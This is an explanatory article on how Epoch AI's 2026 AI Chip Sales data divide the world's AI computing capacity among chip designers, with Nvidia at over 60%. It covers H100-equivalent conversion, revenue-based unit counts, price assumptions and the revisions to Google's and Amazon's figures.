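# How Epoch AI's 2026 estimate divides the world's AI computing capacity among chip designers

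## What Epoch AI estimated and the shares it reported

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the total computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 and each designer's share of it. Nvidia's chips accounted for over 60% of the total, and Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest. Most of these companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch inferred the numbers from revenue, prices, company statements and outside analysts' work. The accuracy of the shares depends on those inferences.

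According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI began in 2021 as volunteers gathering data on hundreds of machine-learning models and became an organization after the success of their 2022 paper on the computing power used in training. It now maintains public databases on AI models, hardware and data centers, and runs its own tests of new models. It takes no position on policy. Its collaborators, listed in its *For press*, include Google DeepMind, which belongs to a company whose chips Epoch AI counts. Donors pay for most of the work. The philanthropy Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

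### Designer, manufacturer and owner

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well, and running it (inference) means applying those numbers to a new input. Both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor. Nvidia calls its AI chips graphics processing units (GPUs), a name they share with the chips in gaming PCs. Epoch counts only data-center chips, leaving out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars.

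Several companies are involved with each of these chips. For example, Google designs the overall architecture of its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Broadcom, another chip company, works out the physical design and manages supply, including placing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes the chips. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the chip estimates explains. Google is therefore both the designer and the owner, while TSMC is the manufacturer. The user may be another company, since Google rents TPUs to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic.

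Nvidia, by contrast, sells the chips it designs and seems to keep very few for itself. The buyers are mostly large cloud companies, which use some of the chips in their own products and rent out the rest. According to Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Owners*, the vast majority of the computing capacity used by the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic is owned by others.

The order of companies depends on whether they are ranked as manufacturers, owners or designers of AI chips. TSMC would be far ahead among manufacturers, because it fabricates the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Google came first among owners at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs, in Epoch AI's comparison of the four largest. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at that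 date. Nvidia leads only among designers. The 60% figure is its share as a designer and does not mean that it controls most of the world's AI computing.

Epoch's published table lists Nvidia, Google and the others under the heading "Chip manufacturer", which can be confusing because they are chip designers. Epoch also made a judgment in crediting TPUs to Google, though Broadcom does much of the work, and Trainium chips to Amazon, though the design firms Marvell and Alchip assist. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset, on chip components, gives the reason that Google and Amazon design these chips and use them in their own AI infrastructure. An analyst might reasonably credit the TPU to Broadcom, which books the revenue, but that would change only the name attached to the share, not its size.

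### The database and the January claim

The shares come from a database called AI Chip Sales, which Epoch released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It initially covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch has since added a sixth designer, Cambricon, also Chinese. Epoch aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data center has switched them on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

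Each row of the table covers one chip model in one calendar quarter. For example, Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s, its newest model at the time, in the third quarter of 2025. The 90% interval, the range that Epoch gives a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 461,000 to 638,000. At an average price of $43,000, the estimated sales come to about $23 billion. The row also lists the chips' combined computing capacity as 1.37 million H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

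The table's figure of 541,067 B300s is an estimate. Epoch AI leaves many of its estimates unrounded because sums of unrounded numbers are slightly more accurate, and it warns readers not to take them as precise. Most of its intervals run from roughly two-thirds of the central estimate to roughly 1.5 times it. The quality of the evidence also varies by company, and Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter and has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident about Amazon.

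On 9 January, the day after the release, Epoch published a short analysis in its *Data Insights* titled "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months". That is growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch has since replaced this rate with about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to its *Trends in AI*. The total computing capacity sold had passed 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

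Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of "total compute" (computing capacity) and attributed "much of the remainder" to Google and Amazon. The analysis gives these shares in a single sentence, which does not include an exact percentage for Nvidia or any figures for Google and Amazon, and does not mention AMD or Huawei. Calculating more precise shares requires adding up the figures in the table.

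### Stock and sales

Epoch's cumulative total counts all the capacity sold since each data series began, including chips that have since worn out or been retired. A designer's share of this total can be quite different from its share of quarterly sales, which cover only the capacity sold within one calendar quarter.

A designer's share of the stock of computing capacity reflects past sales as well as present ones, so it lags when the market shifts. Suppose the only two designers are Alder and Birch. Alder sells 90 units of capacity in each of three quarters, while Birch sells 10 in the first, 30 in the second and 90 in the third. Alder has then sold 270 units and Birch 130, so Alder holds 67.5% of the stock, although its share of third-quarter sales was only 50%. If Alder sells nothing in the fourth quarter and Birch sells another 90 units, Alder's share of sales drops to zero, but it still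 holds about 55% of the stock.

A designer's share of all the capacity sold to date trails changes in its share of current sales, but it trails by less when more of that capacity was sold recently. The table implies that 58% of all the capacity sold by the end of September 2025 had been sold in the previous nine months. Nvidia's two shares are therefore close, at 64.5% of the total at that date and 61% of sales in the third quarter of 2025, and "over 60%" is accurate for both.

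### The shares at the end of September 2025

The shares below are calculated from sums of the figures in the quarterly table attached to the data insight, in the version with estimates dated 28 January 2026. Epoch did not publish these percentages.

| Designer | AI chips counted | Capacity sold (million H100e) | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A100, H100, H200, B200, B300 and versions for China | 10.66 | 64.5% |
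| Google | TPU | 2.80 | 16.9% |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | 1.49 | 9.0% |
| AMD | Instinct | 1.02 | 6.1% |
| Huawei | Ascend 910B and 910C | 0.58 | 3.5% |
| All five | | 16.54 | 100% |

The table has complete quarters for all five designers only through the end of September. Its rows for the fourth quarter of 2025 cover different periods. Nvidia's stop on 26 October and Google's on 2 November, because the financial reports behind them stop there, while Amazon's and Huawei's run through December. AMD has no rows for that quarter. Including the fourth-quarter rows would lower Nvidia's share to 62.9% and raise Amazon's to 10.4%, but only because they cover three months of Amazon's sales and less than one month of Nvidia's.

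On these figures, Nvidia had supplied almost four times as much capacity as Google, and Google had supplied more than Amazon and AMD combined. Google and Amazon together accounted for 73% of the capacity that did not come from Nvidia, which fits Epoch's phrase "much of the remainder". The claim about Nvidia also has some room for error. With its own figure unchanged, Nvidia's share would fall below 60% only if the other four designers had together sold about a fifth more capacity than Epoch estimated.

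An error of that size is possible for the smaller designers, as two revisions in the first three months show. The table is a little newer than the claim, and between the two Epoch revised its Google model. The new version contained 36% more TPU capacity than the old one, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. If that increase applied evenly across the period, the earlier figures would have given Google about 13% of the stock and Nvidia between 67% and 68%. In March 2026, Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's main chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, so the table's 9.0% for Amazon is higher than Epoch now believes. The first revision lowered Nvidia's share and the second raised it, and neither put the 60% figure in doubt, but the shares of Google and Amazon are much less certain.

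### The form of the calculation

Every share in the table comes from the same four steps. Epoch estimates how many chips of each model a designer sold in each quarter. It multiplies that number by the model's speed relative to an H100, which gives H100e. Adding up the results over all models and quarters gives the designer's total, and dividing by the total for all designers gives the share:

share of a designer = (sum of units × H100e per chip, over its own chips) ÷ (the same sum over all designers' chips)

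In the third quarter of 2025, for instance, Epoch estimates that Google received about 729,000 TPU v6e chips and 51,000 of the newer TPU v7. A v6e counts as 0.93 of an H100 and a v7 as 2.33, so these deliveries equal 677,000 and 119,000 H100e, or 796,000 together. Adding up every quarter since late 2022 in the same way gives Google's 2.80 million H100e, which is 16.9% of the 16.54 million total.

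Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step, estimating the number of chips. For Nvidia, Google and AMD, the table's interval in H100e is the interval in units multiplied by a fixed ratio, so it reflects only uncertainty about chip counts. For Huawei, Epoch is also unsure of the chips' speed. Amazon's rows have no intervals because Epoch had no probabilistic model behind them. The methods for counting units also differ by company. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides revenue by an estimated price per chip, and for Google it divides the company's payments to Broadcom by an estimated price per TPU. Amazon's January figure started from the size of a few large data centers, and Huawei's from outside analysts' estimates.

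## How different chips are put on one scale

To convert each designer's chips to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI takes their peak speeds from published specifications and applies this formula:

H100e = units × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The H100's peak is about two quadrillion of these operations per second. The peak of Amazon's Trainium2 is 0.674 times as high, so the 575,000 Trainium2 chips in Epoch's January table for the third quarter of 2025 equal 387,550 H100e.

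An 8-bit number has eight binary digits, so it can take only 256 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The two common kinds are INT8, whose values are evenly spaced, and FP8, whose values are closer together near zero. AI models tolerate the heavy rounding these formats require, and most chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for inference, and that major labs also use them for training. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit speed, which seems fair because storing a model's numbers in 8 bits does not make such a chip's arithmetic any faster.

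"Dense" speed counts every multiplication, even multiplications by zero. Nvidia's recent data-center chips can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, and the company often advertises the resulting "sparse" speed, which is typically twice the dense one. Few models have zeros in the right pattern, so the dense speed is more realistic. Mixing the two by dividing a TPU's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed would halve the estimate of Google's capacity.

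The ratios below come from dividing H100e by units in the January table. The rated power and the price come from the same rows.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | Price (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 12,000 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | 25,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 | 12,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,200 | 37,000 |
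| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 | 43,000 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 225 | 2,704 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 | 4,059 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 960 | 11,737 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 | 4,000 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 750 | 12,500 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 | 20,000 |

Chips from the same company differ as much as chips from different companies. Nvidia's B300 counts as 17 H20s, the slower chips it designed for China to comply with US export rules, and a TPU v7 counts as almost 12 of the older v5e. The ratio for Huawei's chip is an average because the chip's specifications are uncertain.

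The B200 and B300 have the same ratio, although the B300 costs $6,000 more. The B300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, but neither counts toward H100e. It peaks at 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second and the B200 at 9,000 trillion, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and test results from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

Epoch argues that the choice of number format seldom matters, because a chip's speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter, but the B300 is an exception. In an August 2026 comparison of chips' performance per dollar, Epoch multiplied speed by the number of bits, which gives the B300 credit for its 4-bit speed. The published figures imply that a B300 is worth about 3.9 H100s on that measure. Applying the measure to the B300 alone would raise Nvidia's share of sales in the third quarter of 2025 from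 61% to about 67%.

### One quarter counted four ways

The January table also lists power and cost, so the same sales can produce four different sets of shares. The percentages below cover July to September 2025. Like the shares of the stock given earlier, they are sums from the version of 28 January 2026, which predates the cut to Amazon's figures. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

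| Measure | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 38% | 29% | 21% | 4% | 7% | 2.70 million |
| H100e | 61% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3.89 million |
| Rated power | 60% | 15% | 14% | 5% | 6% | 2.12 gigawatts |
| Purchase cost | 77% | 7% | 4% | 4% | 7% | $51.2 billion |

Nvidia comes first on all four measures, but its share is twice as large by cost as by number of chips.

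The number of chips is the least informative measure, because it counts a $4,000 TPU v6e the same as a $43,000 B300. A designer that sold twice as many chips at half the speed would increase its share of the count without supplying more computing capacity.

Rated power is a chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. Nvidia's share is about the same by power as by H100e because its chips that quarter were rated at about 535 watts per H100e, close to the average of 544 for all five designers. Google's chips were rated at 410, so its share is lower by power. Amazon's were rated at 742 and Huawei's at about 950, so their shares are higher. These figures cover only the chips. Epoch estimates that a data center draws roughly twice its chips' combined rating, because servers, networks and the building also use power.

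The shares are most lopsided when measured by cost, largely because the prices do not all include the same things. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell most of their chips to other companies, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes the designer's profit margin. Google and Amazon have mainly used their chips themselves or rented them out, so Epoch uses what they pay their suppliers. That price includes production costs and the supplier's margin, which is typically lower than Nvidia's, but no profit for Google or Amazon. Epoch acknowledges that this makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

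At these prices, each H100e of capacity cost about $16,600 from Nvidia, $5,900 from Amazon and $4,500 from Google. If Google's and Amazon's chips had cost as much per H100e as Nvidia's, Nvidia's share of the total cost would have been 61%, the same as its share of capacity. Huawei also ranks slightly ahead of Google by cost, although Google received six times as much capacity. Cost shares are useful for studying who earns the money but a poor guide to how much computing capacity that money bought.

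Google's cost share may also rise because of a change in how Epoch prices TPUs. Once outside buyers such as Anthropic enter the data, Epoch plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay. The same TPU could then count for more dollars, while its H100e would stay the same.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip often runs below its peak speed because it has to wait for data. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, according to SemiAnalysis, so it has to perform about 600 operations for each byte it reads to reach its peak speed. When generating text, the chip reads the numbers that make up the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses each number in one multiplication and one addition. If each number takes up one byte and the chip serves only one user, it performs two operations per byte, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of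 the time.

Serving hundreds of users at once helps, because the chip can read each number once and use it for all of them. But the chip also has to store data about each user's conversation, so its memory size limits how many users it can serve. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and reads 4.8 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes. Epoch counts each chip as one H100e and combines the two in the same rows of its table.

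Large models also need many chips working together, and those chips have to exchange results. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), an Epoch paper, models the cost of running a language model under four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory), network bandwidth, and latency (delay). The cost model then searches for the best way to divide the work among chips and the best number of requests to process together. H100e covers only arithmetic.

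Tests on real hardware show how large the effect can be. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares Nvidia systems with B300-generation and B200-generation chips running the same large model. The two chips have the same H100e value and memory speed, but the B300 system handled up to 2.83 times as much work, far more than its 50% advantage in 4-bit speed would suggest. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the difference to the B300 system's larger memory, which let it divide up the model in a more efficient way that did not fit on the B200 system. This was the best result for a single model, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

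Software also affects a chip's performance. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 have almost the same 8-bit peak, at 2.54 and 2.53 H100e. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reported that the AMD chip was competitive on performance for its cost when both ran the open-source program SGLang, but fell well behind when the B200 ran Nvidia's own software. Performance can also improve after a chip is sold. Nvidia says that better software alone doubled its throughput on the same hardware, according to The Decoder's article on an industry benchmark, *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

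Epoch calls H100e "an imperfect proxy" and does not claim that it predicts real performance. It argues that operations per second is still the most useful single measure because AI chips exist to perform operations. Peak speeds also have the practical advantage of being available for nearly every chip, unlike measured results. Google did not submit its latest TPU to the benchmark that The Decoder covered, and as of February SemiAnalysis had not added the TPU v7 or Amazon's Trainium3 to its tests. Epoch therefore could not have used either set of results to correct the shares of Google and Amazon, the two largest designers after Nvidia.

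The shares are more reliable than the totals because they stay the same if every chip falls short of its peak speed by the same proportion. Well-tuned programs typically achieve 35% to 50% of a chip's peak, and others as little as 10% to 20%. The shares are wrong only to the extent that some designers' chips fall further short than others'. To match Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, Google's chips would have had to achieve about three times as large a fraction of their peak as Nvidia's did, which seems unlikely. Amazon's would have needed about twice Google's fraction to take second place, which is harder to rule out given how much results vary between systems.

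### Memory bandwidth and inference capacity

Epoch also charts the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped, which has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The chart covers high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in most AI chips. The essay notes that this leaves out designs with memory built into the processor, such as Groq's chips, which can move 150 terabytes per second. The omission does not affect a comparison of the five designers, because Epoch's sales data exclude Groq. But the growth rate is for all chips together, so it does not show whether the designers would rank differently by memory bandwidth.

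Epoch's newer Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, is more informative about the ranking. It considers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The Russian technology site ixbt.com describes these details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year", 2026).

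Long contexts are a sensible case to study because, if current trends continue, demand for computing may soon outrun supply, particularly for long-context work, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. Long contexts also favor chips with large, fast memories and good connections. On the new index, a GB300 (a B300 in one of Nvidia's large multi-chip systems) has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, compared with 2.53 times when capacity is measured in H100e.

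In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch's sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic inference capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6 times (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 accounted for about 73% of inference capacity but 50% of peak 8-bit capacity. The B300 and GB300 supplied 47% of the inference total, and the B200 and GB200 supplied 26%.

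Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14%, which leaves about 13% for all other chips combined, including Nvidia's older models, older TPUs and everything from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia therefore still ranks first and Google second, and Nvidia's share is higher than its roughly 60% in H100e. These figures do not show how the other three designers rank.

The gap between the two measures may widen more slowly in future. Nvidia's switch from the Hopper generation to Blackwell brought an unusually large improvement, and Epoch's model suggests that the next step, from the GB300 to the VR200, will increase inference capacity per chip by about 2.2 times rather than eight.

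The index is calculated from specifications and does not account for how mature each designer's software is. When Epoch checked it against results for one language model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Even if all Blackwell chips fell short by half and the TPU v7 performed as predicted, Blackwell would still have more than twice the TPU v7's inference capacity.

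## How Nvidia's chips are counted

Nvidia supplied almost two-thirds of the capacity in Epoch AI's January table, so an error in its count would shift every other designer's share as well. Epoch AI derives the count from Nvidia's reported revenue and estimated prices:

units of a chip = data-center compute revenue × the fraction from hardware × the chip's share of hardware revenue ÷ its average price

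Nvidia publishes the first number, and its executives give fairly specific clues about each chip's share of revenue when they discuss results with investors. The price is the weakest input because Nvidia rarely discloses it and the largest buyers pay less than others.

### From reported revenue to hardware revenue

Nvidia's "Data Center" revenue covers all its mainstream AI chips. Until 2026 the company split this revenue into compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips). Epoch uses only the compute revenue.

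| Nvidia fiscal year | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| 2024 (February 2023 to January 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| 2026, first three quarters (February to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

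NVIDIA (2025) reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for the last quarter, which ended on 26 October 2025. That is more than in all of fiscal 2024.

Epoch assumed the 75% in the top row because it found no explicit networking figure for 2022. An error would have little effect on the estimate of Nvidia's capacity, since the chips it sold in 2022 make up only 2.5% of that capacity in the table.

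Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware. Excluding the cloud income does not remove any chips from the count, because Nvidia's cloud business mostly runs on chips that Nvidia sold to other companies and rents back, and those sales are already in the data.

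### Dividing the revenue among chip models

The division matters because the amount of capacity a dollar buys varies widely by chip. At Epoch's central prices for 2025, a billion dollars buys about 68,000 H100e if spent on B200s, 39,000 if spent on H100s or H200s, and 13,000 if spent on H20s. Assigning a billion dollars to the wrong chip can therefore change the estimated capacity by a factor of two or more.

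Epoch mostly follows Nvidia's comments to investors. Nvidia said that H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue by January 2023. The H100 and H200, which make up most of the Hopper generation, brought in about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. The next generation, Blackwell, earned $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Within Blackwell, the B300 accounted for perhaps half of revenue by July 2025 and two-thirds by October. The B300 alone supplied most of the capacity Nvidia was selling when Epoch AI released the database.

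Nvidia does not separate the H100 from the H200, or the B200 from the weaker B100, so Epoch puts each pair in one row. Epoch also rounds some minor products down to zero. The main one is the L40, a lower-grade data center chip from 2023, whose revenue the model assigns to the H100. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At Epoch's prices, that would add 65,000 to 100,000 nonexistent H100s to the count, or about 2% of the Hopper total.

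Nvidia made three other chips for China because of US export rules. It made the A800 and H800 until the US government banned them in October 2023, and then the H20 until a ban in April 2025. While exports were legal, these chips made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales. Epoch estimates their revenue largely from China's share of Nvidia's data center sales, which was 19% when the H800 was on sale and about 13% in 2024.

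The table contains 1.7 million of these China-only chips through September 2025. They make up 19% of its Nvidia chips but only 3.5% of Nvidia's capacity, mainly because the H20 is so slow. The table lists about 963,000 H20s for 2024, close to the 1 million that Reuters reported, citing analysts. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch also used the Reuters report to set the H20's price.

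### What Epoch thinks the chips cost

The January table lists a single price for each chip, such as $25,000 for an H100, but Epoch uses that price only to calculate total spending. To count chips, Epoch divides revenue by the price ranges below.

| Chip | Price range (US dollars) | Central price |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | 10,000–15,000 | 12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2022–2023 | 27,000–35,000 | about 30,000 |
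| H100 and H200, 2024 | 25,000–32,000 | 28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | 22,000–30,000 | 25,600 |
| H20, 2024 | 10,000–15,000 | 12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | 10,000–13,000 | 11,400 |
| B200 | 33,000–42,000 | 37,200 |
| B300 | 38,000–49,000 | 43,200 |

CNBC reported in 2023 that an A100 cost about $10,000. Nvidia's own eight-chip A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip, but that price covered the rest of the server and didn't reflect any bulk discount.

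The H100 has the best evidence on price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had made $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips, which comes to $25,000 each. CNBC's analysts put the price at $25,000 to $40,000 in March 2024, and the Financial Times quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 that September. Epoch is less sure about 2023 prices, because buyers reportedly faced a widespread shortage that year.

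Reuters reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000 per H20 in early 2024. It also reported about 1 million H20 chips and over $12 billion in revenue, which works out to a little over $12,000 per chip.

The B200 is harder to price because Nvidia's customers mostly buy it as part of the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million per rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, and the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. These prices include networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and some parts that other companies supply. Huang said in March 2024 that the chip itself would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000 and then widened the range, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

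Epoch also estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75% to 80%, that implies a price of only $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch considers this method less credible, partly because it does not know the B200's margin.

The B300's price range is the B200's plus 10% to 20%. The B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory, which costs Nvidia $1,500 at $15 per gigabyte. If Nvidia earns its usual margin of about 75% on that memory, the price rises by $6,000. HSBC's rack prices differ by a similar amount, about 15%.

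### Chips sold inside servers

Nvidia sells some chips as part of complete servers, so its compute revenue includes money for cases, ordinary processors and other parts. Dividing all of that revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips. The error could be large for a single machine. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips alone.

The average effect is probably much smaller. One 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in 20% of its data center revenue, which would put the non-chip parts below 10%. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the other servers, and Nvidia receives no money for the parts they buy elsewhere. Some parts also count as networking revenue. Epoch widens its price ranges rather than modeling any of this in detail, and it raised the H100 ranges for 2024 and 2025.

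Nvidia would still lead if these prices were somewhat wrong. If every Nvidia chip cost 10% less than Epoch assumes, Nvidia would have sold 11% more chips, and its share of the stock at the end of September 2025 would rise from 64.5% to 66.8%. If every chip cost 10% more, the share would fall to 62.2%. It would fall to 60% if every chip cost about 21% more.

### The last quarter of 2024, step by step

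Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in volume in the fiscal quarter that ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, and reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for that quarter. Taking 97% of that as hardware revenue leaves $10.67 billion, and dividing by the B200's central price estimate of $37,200 gives about 287,000 chips.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Of this fiscal quarter's 91 days, 65 fell in 2024, so 65/91 of the chips, or about 205,000, count toward the last calendar quarter of 2024 and the other 82,000 toward the first calendar quarter of 2025. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the 205,000 chips equal about 518,000 H100e.

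The January table has 201,198 B200s and 508,333 H100e for that quarter, within 2% of this hand calculation. The small difference is unsurprising, since Epoch AI treats prices as probability distributions and not as single numbers. The same steps produce the rest of Nvidia's sales for the quarter:

| Chip | Units | H100e per chip | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 681,252 | 1.00 | 681,252 |
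| H20 | 325,386 | 0.15 | 48,668 |
| B200 | 201,198 | 2.53 | 508,333 |
| All Nvidia | 1,207,836 | | 1,238,253 |

B200s made up 17% of the chips but 41% of the capacity. The estimate assumes constant sales, so it probably counts some B200s too early, because deliveries of a new chip usually rise during its first months. This shifts capacity between quarters without changing the total.

### Comparing the model with Nvidia's own totals

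Epoch is highly confident in its Nvidia series, partly because journalists and analysts cover the company extensively and partly because Nvidia has disclosed totals itself. At a conference in Washington in October 2025, Huang put sales outside China at 4 million Hoppers and, on the slide, 6 million Blackwells.

The 6 million figure counts each large logic die as a GPU, according to small print on the slide. Each Blackwell chip contains two of these dies, so the usual count is 3 million. Nvidia's forecast also suggests that it was counting dies. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected $500 billion from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026 (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell). That would be $25,000 per GPU, which is less than a B200 costs, but $50,000 per two-die chip.

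Counting dies instead of chips also makes the growth look larger. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns* (2025) relayed a comparison of those 20 million units with 4 million Hoppers, a fivefold increase. Hoppers have one die each, so the number of chips rose from 4 million to 10 million, a 2.5-fold increase.

Epoch's model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, about 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer. The Hopper comparison is a weaker test of the model than it looks, because Epoch set the model's prices partly by reference to Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. With the bug fixed, the model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back to almost where it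 had been.

Epoch's division of compute revenue also assigns about $126 billion to the Hopper generation, while Huang said $100 billion. Part of the difference could come from rounding, server parts, software, L40s, or Epoch assigning too little revenue to A100s and Blackwells. L40s alone could not explain it, since Epoch finds it hard to believe that Nvidia sold close to $20 billion of them.

The Blackwell gap is more informative, and rounding does not explain it. Epoch's 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million dies, which Nvidia would not round to 6 million. The upper ends of the 90% intervals for every Blackwell row in the table add up to only 2.97 million chips, short of the disclosed total. The intervals look too narrow, at least for Blackwell.

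Epoch suggests several explanations without choosing among them. One is that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. But shifting enough revenue to lower the Hopper estimate to 4 million would add only about 200,000 chips to the Blackwell estimate, less than half the gap.

Epoch's Blackwell prices may also be too high. To get 3 million chips from the same revenue, the average price would have to fall from about $39,000 to $33,000. That is below the low end of Epoch's ranges for that mix of chips, though slightly above what its production-cost estimate implies for the B200. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch assumes, such as B100s or chips outside the big racks. Those versions are slower, so capacity would rise by less than the chip count.

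Nvidia said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, which also suggests that the model's count is too low. Thirteen weeks at that rate would use about 936,000 chips, while the table lists 651,000 Blackwells for April through June. This is weak evidence, because the rate may not have held for the whole quarter.

Replacing Epoch's Blackwell count with Nvidia's would raise Nvidia's share of the stock at the end of September 2025 from 64.5% to about 66.5%, if the added chips had the same average speed and timing as the ones Epoch counted. Using Nvidia's lower Hopper count as well would make the share about 66%. The discrepancy therefore gives no reason to doubt that Nvidia's share is above 60%.

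### Nvidia's 2026 results

Epoch AI has extended its Nvidia series since January. In April 2026, it used Nvidia's disclosures through January to estimate chip ownership, and put Nvidia's 2025 shipments, measured in H100e, at almost three times those of 2024. Li's later analysis of inference capacity used sales through June. However, in July Epoch's methodology for the sales data still described revenue only through October 2025, and in June its changelog had no newer Nvidia entry. Neither document explains the prices and chip mix behind the 2026 figures.

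Those inputs have become harder to find because Nvidia has changed how it reports revenue. In May 2026, it began dividing data center revenue by type of customer, separating "hyperscale" customers (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) from everyone else (NVIDIA, 2026). It still gave the old division for that quarter.

| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Division |
|---|---|---|
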